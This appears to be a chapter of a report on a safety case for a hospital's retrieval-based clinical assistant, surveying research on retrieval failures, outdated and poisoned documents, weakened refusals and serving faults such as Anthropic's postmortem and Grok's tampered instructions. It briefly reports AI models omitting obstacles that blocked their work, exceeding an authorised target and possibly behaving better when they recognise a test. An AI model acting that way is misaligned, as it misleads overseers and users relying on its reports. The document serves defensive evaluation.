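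Average recall can hide how many questions have missing passages. If ten questions need three passages each, an average recall of 90% means that three of the 30 passages are missing. All three may belong to one question, or they may be spread over two or three. For a safety case, the share of questions for which every needed passage is retrieved is more useful.

Faithfulness is the share of statements in an answer that the retrieved passages support. If a hospital's assistant makes three statements and the passages support two, the answer's faithfulness is 67%. But an answer that copies an outdated dose from a passage scores 100%, and so does one that gives only the usual dose and leaves out the warnings. The hospital therefore has to measure omissions separately.

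Automatic faithfulness scores can also penalize honest refusals. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) applied a standard score to 20 answers. All 20 scored below full marks, including five he had judged free of unsupported claims, partly because the score counts "I don't have that information" as an unsupported statement.

Real searches can be much worse than the 95% success rate in the hospital's example contracts. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, had 18 medical experts judge each stage for 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of a medical exam. Only 21.8% of the first 16 passages retrieved were relevant, and for 31% of questions, none of the 16 was relevant. Together, the 16 passages supported 40.7% of the facts a good answer needed.

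The models then made poor use of what the search found. GPT-4o cited about half of the relevant passages and Llama-3.1-8B about a quarter. Adding retrieval lowered the share of GPT-4o's answers that experts rated factual from 68% to 62%. When the search missed the evidence for a necessary fact, Llama included that fact 39.4% of the time, compared with 46.7% when it answered without any documents. A failed search may therefore suppress a kidney warning that the model would otherwise have given.

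These results come from older models and a search over broad medical literature. Kim and colleagues improved accuracy for all nine models they tested by rewriting the search queries and filtering out irrelevant passages, although the two strongest models still did no better than without retrieval. A narrower collection can help much more. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, adding a single German surgical guideline reduced invented content from 42% to 4%, according to an automatic judge. The hospital's approved documents are more like that guideline than like the broad literature, which is encouraging, but the hospital still needs to measure how well its own search works.

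### Documents that used to be right

An outdated guideline is hard to detect because it is genuine, relevant and well written. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in which the accepted answer had changed, including 87 in medicine. When a model answered a question correctly by itself, they asked it again with a document supporting the old answer. This turned 30% of Llama's correct answers and 37% of Qwen's into wrong ones. When they also told the models to follow the document, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. A single outdated document also overturned 74 of 83 correct medical answers from GPT-5.5, a stronger model.

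The hospital would probably give its assistant such an instruction, for good reasons, so the hospital has to be strict about removing old documents. Ranking newer documents higher reduced the problem by only 4.6 to 10 percentage points. Giving the models dates had little effect, but stating when the old advice stopped applying worked very well for the larger models. Qwen-72B switched to the current answer in all 50 test cases. Stating this would help if the hospital must keep an old protocol for patients who started treatment under it. Otherwise, deletion is safer, especially since the benchmark *HoH* (2025) found that outdated passages do more harm than having no relevant passage.

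### When the passages do not contain the answer

In *Sufficient Context* (2024), Joren, Zhang and colleagues call a set of passages sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question, even if that answer is false. A withdrawn dosing guideline can therefore be sufficient, and an assistant that declines to answer only when passages are insufficient will still repeat the outdated dose.

Models often fail even at the easier task of noticing that information is missing. Joren and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro declined to answer 100% of questions without retrieval but 18.6% with it. Some of this drop is desirable, because retrieval made many questions answerable, but the models also gave wrong answers to many that remained unanswerable.

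Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, edited answerable questions and passages in 176 ways, for example by removing a fact or adding a contradiction. They then tested whether more than 30 models would decline to answer and give the right reason. The best score was 73.0% with one document and 47.4% with several. These scores understate how often models declined, because a refusal with the wrong reason counted as a failure. In the one-document test, GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the necessary refusals. But it also refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered, and nurses would soon stop using such an assistant.

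Instructions can greatly reduce unsupported claims. Mohammadi gave two models three-part questions with documents that often covered only some of the parts. By default, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims for 71% of the uncovered parts, and Llama-3.1-8B did so for 90%. Adding one sentence that told the models to answer only from the documents and admit any gaps reduced these rates to 0% and 6%.

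In the remaining, subtler errors, the models turned "most" into "all", or a usual requirement into a fixed one. The first automatic judge found these errors in 2% and 8% of the covered parts, while a stronger judge found them in 17% and 19% of the same answers. This was a pilot with 30 cases, but the error matters for medicines, where "usually 500 mg" and "500 mg" are different instructions. Pharmacists should mark at least some of these answers themselves.

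Instructing a model to decline works less well when a passage is misleading than when the answer is missing. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) tested three small models that had permission to decline. The models answered at most 3% of questions when the passages contained no answer, but 41.6% when one passage supported a false answer. In 63% of those answers, they repeated the false information. Comparing each answer with the model's answer without documents reduced the 41.6% to 13.3%, but also discarded many correct answers.

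### Altered documents

Someone may also change the collection deliberately. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, tested this on 100 questions, with five passages for each. The model's answers mentioned the attacker's claim for 60 questions when one passage was false, and for 96 when all five were.

The TrustRAG defence reduced the 96 to 32 but left the 60 unchanged, because it removed the false claim from 20 answers and introduced it into 20 others. Attack success rate, the usual measure, can hide this because it often counts only the attacks that a defence stops. Counting mentions is also misleading, since 14 of the 20 new mentions questioned or rejected the claim. Another language model judged that 35 answers endorsed the claim without TrustRAG and 11 did with it.

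Other defences were less reliable. An instruction to be careful with unreliable evidence raised the number of endorsements from 35 to 61. A detector based on search scores caught 59 of 60 affected answers when one passage was false, but none when all five were false. The hospital should therefore test any defence on clean and altered documents, with the defence on and off.

As with poisoned training data, the strongest evidence is a record of who can change the documents. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* recommends provenance checks and controlled access, and warns that retrieved text can contain hidden instructions to the model. The hospital can limit both dangers with the same controls it uses for its fine-tuning examples.

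### Safe models, safe documents and unsafe answers

Retrieval can also weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests, even without tampering. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, first without documents and then with five Wikipedia paragraphs per question. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, evaluated the answers. Letting the models add their own knowledge, instead of using only the paragraphs, made almost no difference.

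The table gives the share of unsafe answers when the model had to use only the paragraphs. The last column combines the two before it, using the 94.7% of questions that received safe documents.

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents | All questions with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3% | 7.8% | 26.1% | 8.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% | 9.2% |
| Phi-3-Medium | 3.5% | 11.7% | 49.2% | 13.7% |
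| Mistral-V0.2 | 8.7% | 19.9% | 60.3% | 22.0% |
| Mistral-V0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% | 37.1% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% | 2.9% |
| Zephyr-Beta | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% | 38.8% |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.5% | 2.7% | 11.2% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% | 8.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% | 12.8% |

Retrieval made eight models much less safe. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers in 7 of 16 risk categories without documents and in all 16 with them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet remained the safest, and Zephyr was already so unsafe that retrieval changed little. Gemma looked safe mainly because it was bad at the task. Given harmless questions and paragraphs containing the answers, it answered only 42.5% correctly and refused 22.2%.

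Unsafe documents explain only a small part of the increase. For Llama-3-8B, 81.8% of the unsafe answers followed safe documents. The choice of questions cannot explain the increase either. Even if all the unsafe answers Llama-3-8B gave without documents had been to questions that later received safe documents, its initial rate of unsafe answers to those questions would have been about 0.3%, far below 7.9%.

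An and colleagues read a sample of these answers and found two patterns. Sometimes the model put harmless information to a harmful use, such as by turning a paragraph about police GPS trackers into advice on evading the police. In other cases it added harmful details from its own knowledge, despite instructions to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that safety training consists mostly of questions without documents, and so may not cover requests to summarise sources. A single document was enough to change the model's behaviour, and more documents generally made it worse.

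The researchers labelled a document unsafe only when two models agreed, so some of the documents labelled "safe" may have contained part of a harmful answer. They also did not control how closely the documents matched each question.

### Separating safety from capability

In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) controlled for this by choosing the documents in advance. They asked five open models 346 harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, documents that included the harmful answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and random documents on safe subjects such as gardening.

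They also measured separately several things that a single safety score combines. They used harmless questions to test whether a model could use documents at all. For harmful questions, they checked whether the answer was accurate, whether at least two of three classifiers labeled it unsafe, and whether the model refused because it was unwilling to answer or because it lacked the information. The table shows how often each model answered accurately.

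| Model | Harmless, answer included | Harmful, no documents | Harmful, answer included | Harmful, same topic | Harmful, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90.1% | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.8% | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 84.4% | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 91.9% | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4% | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

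All five models used documents well, so none could appear safe just because it was bad at using them, as the earlier Gemma had. The researchers expected the models that did best on harmless questions to also give the most harmful answers. Instead, the correlation was negative (−0.70), but five models are too few to rule out chance.

The classifiers labelled answers unsafe most often when the documents included the harmful answer. With documents on the same topic, Gemma, Llama and Ministral gave unsafe answers at about their original rates or below, Phi was slightly above its own, and only Qwen became clearly less safe. Random documents gave the safest results, so longer prompts alone do not explain the unsafe answers. But many of the refusals with random documents were for lack of information, which does not show that the models were unwilling to help.

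RAG-Safety-Bench therefore confirms that a model that is safe without documents may not be safe with them. It revises the claim about safe documents, because their effect seems to depend strongly on the model. The two studies also used different questions. RAG-Safety-Bench leaves out specialised advice, including medical advice, so it does not cover the hospital's main subject.

A third experiment, reported in *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026), gave eight open models web pages that warned against a harmful act. Its results agree with the earlier study's for the three models that both tested. Harmfulness rose a lot for Qwen-2.5-7B, rose by a small and statistically unreliable amount for Llama-3.1-8B, and did not rise for Gemma-3-12B. The average across all eight models rose from 1.80 to 2.25 on a scale from 1 to 5, which seems to conflict with the earlier study,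 but four of the eight were Qwen models. Six commercial models showed increases of 0.07 to 0.61 points.

The classifiers that judge the answers are another source of uncertainty. In RAG-Safety-Bench, one classifier flagged 24.0% of answers about cyberattacks and another flagged 4.2%, but for chemical weapons the second flagged about twice as many as the first. To choose a classifier, the hospital should compare each candidate's decisions with those of its own staff on the harms that concern it.

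### Why a test of the model alone does not carry over

For a harmful question $q$, the chance that a system with retrieval gives an unsafe answer is

$$\Pr(\text{unsafe}\mid q)=\sum_{d}\Pr(d\mid q)\,\Pr(\text{unsafe}\mid q,d),$$

where $d$ is the set of passages that the search returns. A test of the model alone measures the case with no passages. If the assistant always retrieves something, that case never occurs in use, so the test result does not appear in the sum at all.

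The hospital cannot correct the supplier's figure with a safety margin either, because the effect of retrieval varies between models. In the experiment by An and colleagues, retrieval multiplied the rate of unsafe answers by about 30 for Llama-3-8B and by 3.6 for GPT-4o, but hardly changed it for Zephyr. Retrieval can also change how models rank on safety. In RAG-Safety-Bench, Qwen was the third safest of the five models without documents and the least safe with documents on the topic.

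An and colleagues found that most of the prompts they had optimised to defeat a model without documents failed when the model was given documents. An assistant that resists a supplier's list of known attacks may therefore still be vulnerable to attacks designed for retrieval.

Safety filters need new tests as well. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025), adding retrieved text changed filters' verdicts on users' questions in 10.9% of cases and on answers in 8.4%, mostly for the worse.

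The supplier's tests are still useful for choosing a model, since the models that were safest without documents were often still among the safest with them. Answers to ordinary questions may be unaffected, as *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) found no significant loss of safety on 250 harmless prompts. The hospital's main concern here is the rare user who asks for help harming somebody.

### A hazard analysis that includes the user

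These experiments all stop at the answer, but harm usually requires a person to act on it. *Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems* (Charnetzki and Pomales, 2025) follows the process further. Charnetzki and Pomales, of the non-profit research organisation MITRE, presented the analysis at the Systems Engineering Research Center on behalf of the US Department of Defense. They used Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which looks for hazards in the way people and equipment interact. They identified six scenarios and rated them for a fictional assistant that helps business analysts.

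| Scenario | Technical risk | Severity | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bad answer goes unnoticed | High | High | User trials, answer correctness, search measures and faithfulness, model benchmarks |
| A malicious user obtains harmful content | High | Moderate | Simulated attacks, model benchmarks |
| Users rely on the system too much or too little | Moderate | Moderate | User trials |
| Users cannot correct a bad answer | Low | High | User trials |
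| Somebody uses the system for an unauthorised task | Low | Moderate | Simulated attacks |
| A harmless request produces unacceptable content | Low | Low | Simulated attacks, model benchmarks |

Recall and faithfulness help with only one of the six scenarios, although it has the highest ratings. Two others depend entirely on user trials. The hospital would need its own ratings, and overreliance would probably rate higher on a night shift with no pharmacist nearby than in a business report.

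The list includes malicious users but no scenario in which somebody alters the documents, so the hospital should add one. Charnetzki and Pomales suggest benchmarking the model alone as one way to test for harmful content, partly because testers may have limited access to a system. The retrieval experiments suggest that these benchmarks should only supplement tests of the complete assistant. The presentation describes a method but gives no test results, so its ratings remain expert judgement.

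For the hospital's assistant, the claims about retrieval could look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What cancels it |
|---|---|---|
| The documents are correct | Two pharmacists check each document before it enters the collection | Somebody finds an error, or a safety notice contradicts a document |
| The documents are current | A named owner and review date for each; a daily comparison of the index with the list of approved versions | A review is overdue, or a withdrawn version is still in the index |
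| Only authorised staff have changed the collection | An access log; a program that compares each file with its approved version | A file changes without a record |
| The search finds every passage the answer needs | The share of test questions for which all needed passages reach the model, by ward and medicine | New search software, a new way of splitting documents or a large addition to the collection |
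| The answer follows the passages | Pharmacists mark unsupported statements, strengthened wording and missing warnings | The model, its instructions or the number of passages changes |
| The assistant declines when the passages are not sufficient | Tests with missing, partial and conflicting passages; the rate of needless refusals | The model or instructions change, or staff report invented answers |
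| The assistant refuses harmful requests | Harmful questions put to the complete assistant, with the real documents and filters | The model, search or filters change, or the documents cover a new subject |
| Staff notice and correct bad answers | Trials in which nurses and doctors meet deliberate errors | The screen design or staffing changes, or trials show that staff have stopped checking |

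## What failures in deployed systems show about serving

The hospital's test results are evidence about the wards only if the assistant nurses use behaves like the one the pharmacists tested. This is the central claim about serving, and it needs support even though serving succeeds 99.9% of the time in the example contracts. Anthropic and xAI, which have far more engineers than a hospital, have both described cases in which users got something different from what the company intended. Both companies traced these failures to the software and instructions around the model.

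### Three faults in serving Claude

Anthropic runs its Claude models on chips from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google. Customers reach the models through Anthropic's own service or Amazon's or Google's cloud, and the company aims for the same quality everywhere. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes three faults that made some answers worse in August and early September.

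| Fault | Models and dates | Share of requests | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4, from August 5 | 0.8% at first; 16% in the worst hour | New routing rules from September 4 |
| Unlikely words became likely | Opus 4 and 4.1, August 25–28; Sonnet 4, August 25 to September 2 | Not given | Return to the earlier setting on September 2 |
| The most likely word sometimes disappeared | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4, from late August | Not given | Return to the earlier code from September 4; later a more exact method |

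In the first fault, Anthropic's routing software mistakenly sent some ordinary requests to servers that the company was preparing for very long inputs, of up to a million tokens. On August 29, a routine change to how engineers spread work between servers unintentionally sent many more requests to the long-input servers. The routing was also "sticky", so if a user's first request went to the wrong server, the next one probably would too. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

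If the hospital's assistant receives 500 questions a day, 0.8% of them is four. Staff could easily dismiss four odd answers as the model's ordinary mistakes, and with sticky routing the same nurse might get all four.

The second fault was a wrong setting on the servers with Google chips. A user who asked a question in English might get an answer with a Thai greeting in the middle, or code with obvious errors.

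The third fault had a longer history. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the serving software chooses one, usually from among the most probable. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers found that their software for Google chips sometimes dropped the most probable token. The model calculated its probabilities in a 16-bit number format, but the compiler, which translates code for the chip, had moved some steps to 32 bits to save time. As a result, steps that should have agreed on the most probable token no longer did. The engineers added a workaround.

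In August 2025 the engineers rewrote the code to remove the cause of the first fault, and took out the workaround because they thought they no longer needed it. The workaround had also been hiding a second fault, in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. This method sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests the chips process together). Whether the fault appeared also depended on which operations had run beforehand and whether the engineers' debugging tools were switched on.

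The postmortem dates this deployment to August 25 in one place and August 26 in another. The company's notice at the time, which the programmer Willison (2025) quotes, gives August 26. The one-day discrepancy would matter to a hospital, which would need to know exactly which answers came from the faulty version.

### Why the evaluations missed them

Anthropic's engineers normally run benchmarks and safety evaluations, make spot checks, and try each change on a small group first, but none of this caught the faults. The company explains that its evaluations were noisy and that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Each fault also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so engineers could not identify a single cause from the complaints. Privacy rules limited their access to conversations, especially those that users had not reported.

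Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not start investigating until late in the month. According to its public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), the company had found the causes of all the reported problems by September 12, more than five weeks after the first fault began.

The first fault would have been very hard to find from an overall score. Suppose a model fails on 10% of test questions normally and on 30% when they go to the wrong server. With 0.8% of questions misrouted, the failure rate rises from 10% to 10.16%. For an 80% chance of detecting a change from $p_1$ to $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, a team needs about

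$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

questions before the change and as many after it. Here that is about 555,000 each time. If the team tests the two kinds of server separately, it compares 10% with 30% and needs only about 60 questions on each. It does have to know that both kinds exist and that users' questions can reach them.

Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken software, promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the live system, and added a check for unexpected characters. That check would catch a Thai word in an English answer but not a wrong dose in fluent English, the failure the hospital has most reason to fear.

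### Changes to Grok's instructions

xAI's chatbot Grok replies to posts on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. on May 14, 2025, somebody changed its standing instructions to make it give a particular response on a political topic. For a few hours, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide", even when asked about a baseball player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025).

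xAI already had a review process for changes to the instructions. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes its admission that somebody had circumvented it. The company promised further checks and published Grok's instructions. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February. A written rule that somebody reviews every change is therefore weak evidence. The hospital needs software that refuses to release new instructions until a second person has approved them, and a test in which somebody tries to get round it.

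The next failure came less than two months later. Late on July 7, an update to other code reactivated withdrawn instructions that changed how Grok interpreted users' posts. Grok praised Hitler and repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories. The update was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI then removed the old code and reorganised the system.

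A check on the instruction file might have caught the May change but missed this one. If other software adds text after loading the approved file, the file and its hash stay the same. The hospital's check therefore has to cover all the text that reaches the model, except for the question and the retrieved passages, which change every time.

In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2025), lawmakers asked which checks the company had introduced after May and whether its tests before release had given any warning. They also asked about an update released on July 4, whereas xAI blamed one released on July 7. A dated record of each configuration, with some of its answers, would help show whether both updates played a part.

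xAI soon reported two more faults, this time in how Grok 4 used web searches. When users asked for its surname, the model searched the web and picked up a meme about Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". When they asked what it thought, it looked for the opinions of xAI or Musk. The company changed the instructions again to reduce both problems, as Willison (2025) recorded. Changing instructions is a quick repair, but it also creates a configuration that nobody has tested yet. The surname fault has a parallel in the hospital, where a bad answer that somebody pastes into a ward document could later come back as a retrieved passage.

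### One model behind several interfaces

Users of the same model can also get different safeguards depending on how they reach it. McQue (2026) reported on a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, published by the US broadcaster NPR. In October, 14% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

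Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface, through which companies connect Claude to their own software. The nonprofit answered that it got similar results on the web interface. If so, missing safeguards cannot explain most of the errors. The strength of this reply depends on how many questions the testers asked through each interface. If Claude was wrong a third of the time on both, asking 100 questions through each would leave a margin of error of about 13 percentage points on the difference. A margin of five points would require about 680 questions through each.

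The dispute matters to any organisation that builds its own assistant, because such assistants usually connect to the supplier's model through a developer interface. If Anthropic's explanation is even partly right, the organisation cannot assume that the safeguards on the supplier's website also cover that connection. It has to ask which ones do and then test them.

Anthropic's published figures on election use come from its consumer app, so they don't cover applications built by developers, but they show how quickly use can change. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.51% of US conversations during one recent week were about elections or voting. Its *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) puts the share on Election Day at more than 5%. A fault in answers about voting would therefore have affected roughly ten times as large a share of conversations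 that day, when accurate answers mattered most. A hospital could see a similar jump in questions about one medicine during an outbreak.

Software around the model can also make it safer. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports two tests in which the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce these omissions. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), drawing on OpenAI's safety documentation, reports that the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests.

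This improvement applies to Codex, and a company that uses the same models without those instructions should assume the higher rate until its own tests show otherwise. In the hospital, the missing file could be a guideline that the search failed to open. If the answer doesn't mention the failure, the nurse who receives it has no reason to check further.

Published safety scores may describe a configuration that no customer uses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases "without production safeguards", compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra. The wording leaves unclear whether the newer model had those safeguards during the test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* states that error rates in one set of safety tests do not represent average use, because the company built the tests around cases that its earlier models handled badly. The hospital therefore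 cannot use such scores in its calculation for the whole chain.

### What incident reports leave out

None of these accounts shows how common serving faults are. Companies can describe only the faults they notice, and they choose which of those to publish. Anthropic says it does not usually share this much technical detail. A company that publishes many incidents may have unreliable servers or may just be more open than its competitors.

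Even at one company, faults are hard to count, because two notices can describe the same one. Willison mentions serving bugs that Anthropic had reported earlier, which affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours. That duration fits the dates the postmortem gives for the corrupted output, so both reports probably describe the same fault.

The reports also contain little about harm. Anthropic's percentages count requests sent to the wrong server, not wrong answers, and the postmortem gives no results on whether Claude still refused dangerous requests. The explanations come from the companies, and outsiders cannot easily check them. A hospital can use the reports to list mechanisms to test for, and to see that a fault may last a month before anybody finds the cause, but it cannot derive a failure rate for serving from them.

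### Why identical questions get different answers

A served model can give different answers to the same question even when nothing is broken. This is usually deliberate, and a setting called temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so every run should give the same answer.

In practice, a model's answers can still vary even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes a test that gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting. The model produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New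 York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City".

The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, for example, $(1000 + 4) + 4$ gives 1000, because the computer rounds each 4 away, while $1000 + (4 + 4)$ gives 1010. A server processes requests in batches, and the most efficient order of addition depends on the batch size. The differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks, and from then on the model is continuing a different text.

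A model can give different results for the same request mainly because the number of other people using the server varies, which changes the batch size. Thinking Machines showed that the usual calculations give identical results when the server receives exactly the same set of requests, so the main cause is not, as many engineers had thought, that parallel processors finish their work in an unpredictable order. Tests on a quiet server at night may therefore cover different batch sizes from those on a busy morning.

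This difference was harmless because Queens is part of New York City, but it would be harmful if the near tie were between adding a kidney warning and ending the answer. If the assistant left out the warning in eight runs out of 1,000, the pharmacists would have to ask the question 373 times for a 95% chance of seeing the omission at least once.

Thinking Machines then rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. This slowed serving. In a speed test with a smaller model, the new software, which the company had not fully optimised, took 42 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers instead of 26. A hospital with 500 questions a day could probably accept that, though a company with millions of users might not. Repeatable answers can still be wrong, but if the assistant leaves out a warning every time, a single test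 is enough to find the problem.

### What a smaller number format can change

Engineers also change a model's arithmetic on purpose. They can store each parameter in fewer bits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. But 4 bits can represent only 16 different values, so the software has to round the parameters heavily. Unlike the effect of batch size, this rounding is the same for every question, so the hospital would in effect always be using a slightly different model.

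Anthropic's third fault shows that even mixing 16-bit and 32-bit steps can cause trouble. But that fault was a programming problem, so it can't be used to estimate how much a correctly compressed model changes. The effect depends on the model and the compression method, so the hospital has to measure it on the version it serves.

An overall safety score is a poor way to compare a compressed model with the original, because when two possible answers are nearly tied, rounding can correct an error or introduce one. Suppose the 16-bit and 4-bit versions each make 30 dangerous errors in 1,000 tests. The 4-bit version may have corrected 12 of the old errors and introduced 12 new ones. If the new errors all concern children's doses, the change of format has created a problem that the score doesn't show.

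The hospital should therefore compare the two versions' answers to each question. A program can set aside identical answers, leaving the pharmacists to judge the rest. By the same calculation as for the whole assistant, about 3,000 representative questions without a new dangerous error would show that the format adds fewer than 1 such error per 1,000 questions. Rounding may affect doses, warnings and refusals differently, so each needs its own comparison.

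### Showing that the tested and served systems match

The hospital should begin by recording everything that can change an answer, including the model file, number format, type of chip, compiler, serving software, sampling settings, complete instructions, filters, routing rules and search index. Filters belong in the record because, like SMIRK's monitor, they can cause failures as well as prevent them. The record also has to include settings that nobody deliberately chose, such as the default-on compiler option that allowed Anthropic's mixed number formats.

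Software can attach a short code that identifies the whole configuration to every answer and raise an alarm if the code is not on the approved list. This check would reveal a question sent to the wrong server, provided each kind of server calculates the code from its actual settings. The pharmacists' tests are still needed, because the check would not reveal a compiler fault that was already present when they ran them.

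Some approved configurations will differ on purpose, for example because the hospital has two kinds of server. Where the chips and software are the same and the arithmetic is repeatable, the answers must match exactly, and a single difference is enough to start an investigation. Results can still differ between types of chip or versions of the software. In that case engineers can give both configurations the same text and compare the probabilities of the next token:

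$$D = \sum_w p(w)\,\ln\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}.$$

Here $p(w)$ is the probability of token $w$ in the tested configuration and $q(w)$ is its probability in the served one. $D$ is zero when $p$ and $q$ are equal for every token. Thinking Machines used this measure to compare the software that trains a model with the software that runs it. In one training run, $D$ stayed around 0.001 with occasional spikes. When the company made the calculations in both pieces of software identical, $D$ stayed at zero.

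Suppose that at some point in an answer, the tested assistant has a 60% chance of starting a warning and a 40% chance of ending the answer. If the chances in the served version are 55% and 45%, $D$ is about 0.005. If the served version can no longer start the warning there, as could happen with Anthropic's third fault, $D$ is infinite. An ordinary benchmark might miss this, because the model could still add the warning later. The engineers have to use realistic batch sizes and compare the probabilities that remain after the software has selected its candidates, because Anthropic's fault was in that selection step. They should also look at the largest values of $D$, because an average over thousands of harmless words could hide one dangerous difference.

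Comparing probabilities does not test the remaining steps between the model and the nurse. The pharmacists should also put the same questions through every interface that staff use, such as ward computers, phones and any link from the patient-record system, and judge the answers as they appear on the screen. If a phone cuts off the last line of an answer, the nurse may miss a warning that the model wrote.

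After release, the hospital needs two kinds of live check because they detect different problems. In the first, a program sends a fixed set of questions to every server each day through the normal interface. This check is better at detecting serving faults because the pharmacists already know the right answers, and 60 questions per server may be enough to reveal a large drop in quality.

The second is a random sample of real answers. It covers questions that the testers did not think of, but it detects small faults slowly. Suppose pharmacists read 50 of the 500 answers each day, and a fault affects 0.8% of answers and makes a fifth of those visibly wrong. The pharmacists would have a 43% chance of seeing at least one visibly wrong answer within a week, and a 91% chance within 30 days. Anthropic found that requests broke its election rules at a rate of about 0.002%. At that rate, even a sample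 as large as the 250,000 conversations it analysed before the midterms would contain only about five such requests.

Real answers can also reveal problems that tests miss, because a model that behaves better when it recognises a test could pass on the exact configuration that nurses use and still behave worse on the ward. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised evaluations than it had found for the model's predecessor. Since real questions may contain details about patients, the hospital should decide before release who may read them. Otherwise its engineers could face the same obstacle as Anthropic's. The hospital can also test its monitoring by secretly sending some of the daily questions to a deliberately faulty copy of the assistant and timing how long staff take to notice.

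Noticing a fault helps only if somebody can then stop it. The number of affected answers is roughly

$$N = q\,s\,(t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{stop}}),$$

where $q$ is the number of questions a day, $s$ is the share that the fault affects, and the times are in days. With 500 questions a day, a fault in 0.8% of answers that lasts 30 days affects 120 of them. A fault in every answer that lasts 16 hours, as long as Grok's withdrawn instructions were live, affects about 333. Better monitoring would help most with the first, whereas for the second the hospital also needs a quick way to switch the assistant off.

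Switching off one interface may leave another running. When xAI froze Grok's account on X in July, people could still use the chatbot privately, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. A fix can also reach different platforms at different times. Anthropic first deployed its new routing rules on September 4, completed the change on its own platforms and Google's cloud by September 16, and was still extending it to Amazon's when it published its postmortem.

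The hospital should therefore practise shutting the assistant down and returning it to its previous version. In a shutdown drill, staff switch the assistant off, time how long the last screen takes to stop giving answers, and check that nurses can still find a dose in the approved documents. At least one drill should take place on a night shift. In a fallback drill, staff restore the previous version. They should also check its instructions and documents, because an old version may bring back material that the hospital has deliberately withdrawn.

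The hospital could divide its serving argument into seven claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What cancels it |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses use a configuration that the pharmacists tested | A configuration code with every answer; a program that compares it with the approved list | An unknown code appears, or the code leaves out a setting that affects answers |
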